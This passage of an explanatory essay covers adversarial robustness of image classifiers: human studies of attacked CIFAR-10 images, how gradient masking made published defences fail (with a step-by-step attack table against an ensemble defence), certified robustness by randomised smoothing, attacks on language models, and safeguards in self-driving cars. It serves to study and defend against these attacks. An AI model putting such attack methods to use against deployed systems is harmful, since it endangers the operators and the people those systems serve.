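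The same formula predicts a ceiling near 90 percent, even with unlimited, perfect artificial images. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. This forecast is less reliable than the earlier predictions because it extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation used in the largest training run. It also covers only one family of networks and one way of training them.

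To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people got about 64 percent right on average, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would have been 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

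The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, apparently because the attack had changed what the picture showed.

A network that saw exactly as people do would therefore score below 100 percent on this benchmark. But invalid images account for only 28 percent of the record network's failures. When the researchers removed these images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people rose to 96.46 percent, so invalid images don't explain most of the gap between them.

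The agreement between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence, because the share of attacked images that are invalid could rise as networks improve. Attacks on an undefended network mostly add speckle that people ignore, but to fool a very robust network, an attacker usually has to change what people see. Three researchers from the same team are also a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that even unaltered ones can be hard to recognize.

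Later studies give further reasons to doubt that robust accuracy measures human-like vision. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, researchers generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Since one network in each pair had to match the person's choice, the four networks had to average 50 percent, but none did much better than the others. Their scores ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 percent. Another 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

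*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines the opposite mistake, in which a network keeps its answer after a change so large that people no longer recognise the picture. On such CIFAR-10 images, the network kept the right answer every time, while a separate recognition model used in place of people got only about 49 percent right. A pilot with five people found the same pattern. Adversarial training did not reduce this error, which makes sense because it rewards a network only for keeping its answer.

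### Why many published defences failed

RobustBench lists five published defences with a robust accuracy of 7.4 percent or less. Defences often fail like this because of gradient masking, which hides the slopes that attackers follow but does not make the network less fragile.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel value then usually has no effect, so the calculated slopes are zero and give the standard search no direction to follow. But a change of 8 can push nearly any value to a neighbouring multiple. An attacker can find a harmful change using the same network without the rounding and then use it against the defended version.

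*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists other ways to make slopes useless, such as adding randomness or making them extremely small or large. Developers can do this by accident. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defence papers at one leading conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, provide a detailed recent case. The defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, takes a guess from many of the network's layers, and combines the guesses with a rule designed to ignore outliers. It seemed promising because changes calculated on it looked meaningful to people, as they do for networks that really are robust. The researchers attacked 100 test images from each collection and added one improvement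 at a time:

| Attack, with each row from the fourth adding to the one before | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard iterative search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that simply averages the guesses | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the slopes over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

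None of these techniques was new. The large drop in the fourth row shows that the rule for combining guesses had mostly hidden the weakness. Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from adversarial training, defences supported only by experiments "all end up broken without exception". But their first test was also wrong. A programming error let the changes build up over successive rounds, to as much as 160/255, so they measured almost no robustness. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error and describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). He reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20 percent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence.

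Someone who invents a defence has to choose which attacks to test it against before publishing, and an attacker can then study the finished defence and design an attack against it.

### Whether larger models make the problem harder

In *Position*, a 2026 paper in the International Conference on Machine Learning proceedings, Rando, Zhang and colleagues write that even robustness to small image changes is largely unsolved. They argue that the field has moved to language models, whose problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

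An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but someone has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Automatic searches for attacks also work poorly on language models because text changes in whole words, while pixels can be adjusted gradually using gradients. People still find stronger attacks by hand. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat. With vision-language models, an attacker who has the weights can again use gradients to adjust the image input, but the models' free-text answers make success harder to define.

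Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their argument: progress may look slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security problems, newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They reply that models have improved mostly against typical attacks and hardly at all against the worst ones, and that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated or secret safeguards. Their pessimism fits language models better than image classifiers, for which the CIFAR-10 record shows slow but measurable progress.

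Adversarial training may also help newer models make better use of reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that extra computation while answering protected vision-language models against altered images mainly if the models had already received some adversarial training. This could help explain why longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5, though its training is not public.

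### What a proof can guarantee

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. The best known for large networks is randomised smoothing. Developers train a network on noisy images. To classify a picture, the computer makes many copies, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the winner stays the same for any change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

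R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts all the possible noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new sets of copies still largely overlap. In the worst case, a change of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. A change of 1.16 shifts each by 2.33, which brings the two probabilities to a tie at 50 percent.

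The computer has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule of three implies with 95 percent confidence that p_A is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 2.0. A car that has to read many frames per second can't easily process even 1,000 copies of each frame.

A radius of 1.16 is small. If an attacker spreads a change of that length evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each pixel value moves by about 5/255, less than the usual budget of 8/255. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value moves by less than 0.8/255, which is below the smallest step an image file can store. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes all three of its values by 1, which gives a length of 1.73, so the proof doesn't cover that change.

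Other methods calculate limits on a network's outputs without adding noise. RobustBench lists a network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent at 8/255, while the best known attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64 percent. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so a stronger attack could lower the second figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73 percent on unaltered images.

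If a correctly classified picture has a valid certificate, no attack within the certified limit can change its classification. The premise that no known intervention removes the failures is therefore too strong when the changes to the picture are small.

Such a proof does not cover unusual scenes, however. A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same near one particular picture, but not that the answer is right. If the network labels an overturned lorry "bridge", the certificate guarantees only that it will give nearby pictures the same wrong label. Ordinary changes in a scene are also far too large for the certificate to cover. Brightening every pixel value of a 224-by-224 picture by a tenth of the full range is a change of length 39, more than 30 times the radius of 1.16. To certify a network for snow or overturned lorries, engineers would need a mathematical description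 of every picture that such scenes can produce, which nobody has.

To handle natural variation, developers mostly rely on better data and targeted training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that targeted methods can make vision-language models more robust to such variation, though often with trade-offs.

### Safeguards around the network

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes misread a scene, and try to keep the mistake from causing harm. One way is to add sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle in one of 1,000 scenes, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in one of a million. But if heavy spray blinds both in one of 10,000 scenes, the combined rate is about 100 times higher. Sensors with different weaknesses help most, and only if the software uses their data well. In Tempe, the car hit a pedestrian whom its radar and lidar had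 detected more than five seconds earlier.

Some safeguards don't depend on correct labels. A car can brake for any solid object in its path, even if its network misclassifies the object or can't classify it at all. Such a rule might have prevented the Tempe crash. But it also makes the car brake for harmless things such as plastic bags or steam, and Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms. Engineers still have to decide how much evidence of an obstacle should trigger the brakes.

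Companies can also restrict where and when a system operates, as Waymo did when it limited freeway driving during its construction-zone recall. This works best when the car can check the restriction without interpreting images. The car can use a map to stay within a city, but it needs a way to recognise fog to avoid driving in it. Restrictions also can't exclude every edge case, since a lorry can overturn on any permitted street.

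Human backup failed in Tempe and Austin, and in Baltimore County police arrived even though staff had correctly cancelled the gun alert. People who rarely need to intervene may stop paying attention. A remote assistant can help only if the car sends a request, and it may never send one if it misreads a scene with high confidence.

Together, these safeguards can still work very well, as Waymo's low crash rates show. They reduce harm without removing the misreadings, and engineers can often test them without knowing why a network confused one object with another.

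### Controlling what nobody can fully explain

These safeguards suggest an objection to the demand for understanding, which is that engineers have often controlled things they could not fully explain. One example is metal fatigue, in which repeated loads can break a metal part even when each load is far too small to break it at once. In the nineteenth century, August Wöhler tested railway axles and recorded how many repetitions they survived at different loads. Engineers could use such results to choose safe loads long before anyone understood how cracks form inside the metal.

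They still rely on formulas fitted to tests. A common one describes how far a crack grows with each repetition of the load:

growth per repetition = C · (ΔK)^m

ΔK increases with the stress range and the crack length, and engineers measure the constants C and m on samples of the alloy. For many steels m is about 3, so halving the stress range slows the crack's growth to about an eighth of its speed. If a crack takes 30,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one, inspecting every 10,000 flights gives about three chances to find it. If each inspection has an independent 90 percent chance of finding the crack, all three will miss about one such crack in 1,000.

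Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law is similar in spirit. It is a fitted curve that forecasts performance without explaining why attacks work, and developers used it to build a better network. How far this approach can go depends on whether vision networks share the properties that make fatigue manageable, chiefly stable materials, measurable safety margins and repeatable tests.

An engineer who has tested one version of a network can't assume that the results hold for the next. Networks that differ only in the random seed can have the same test accuracy but cope quite differently with damaged images, whereas two batches of the same alloy behave much alike. A network's weights don't wear out as metal does, but developers keep replacing the network, and the scenes change as a fleet enters new cities or seasons.

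Safety margins are harder to apply to perception systems. An engineer can calculate the stress in a wing and compare it with the stress the metal can bear. For small pixel changes, a certified radius plays a similar role. But there is no accepted measure of how unusual a scene is, so engineers can't say that a system can handle scenes twice as unusual as those it will meet. A network's confidence score is a poor substitute because it can be very high when the network is wrong.

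Tests of vision networks are easy to repeat, because the same network normally gives the same answer to the same file, but it is hard to predict from them how the network will handle other pictures. A network can read one picture correctly and misread another that looks identical to a person. In metal fatigue tests, samples vary, but their average life changes fairly smoothly with the load, so engineers can learn a lot about the loads in between by testing a few. Most misreadings also have no warning sign comparable to a growing crack, which an inspector could find before the metal fails.

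The comparison with fatigue is strongest when nobody is trying to cause a failure and conditions stay much the same. RobustBench lists a leading system with 92.78 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with common kinds of damage and 96.56 percent on undamaged ones. Developers can measure a loss like that and plan for it. The comparison is weaker when there is an attacker, because engineers who test a wing for fatigue assume that its loads come from weather and use, not from someone who has studied the wing to find the load that will break it.
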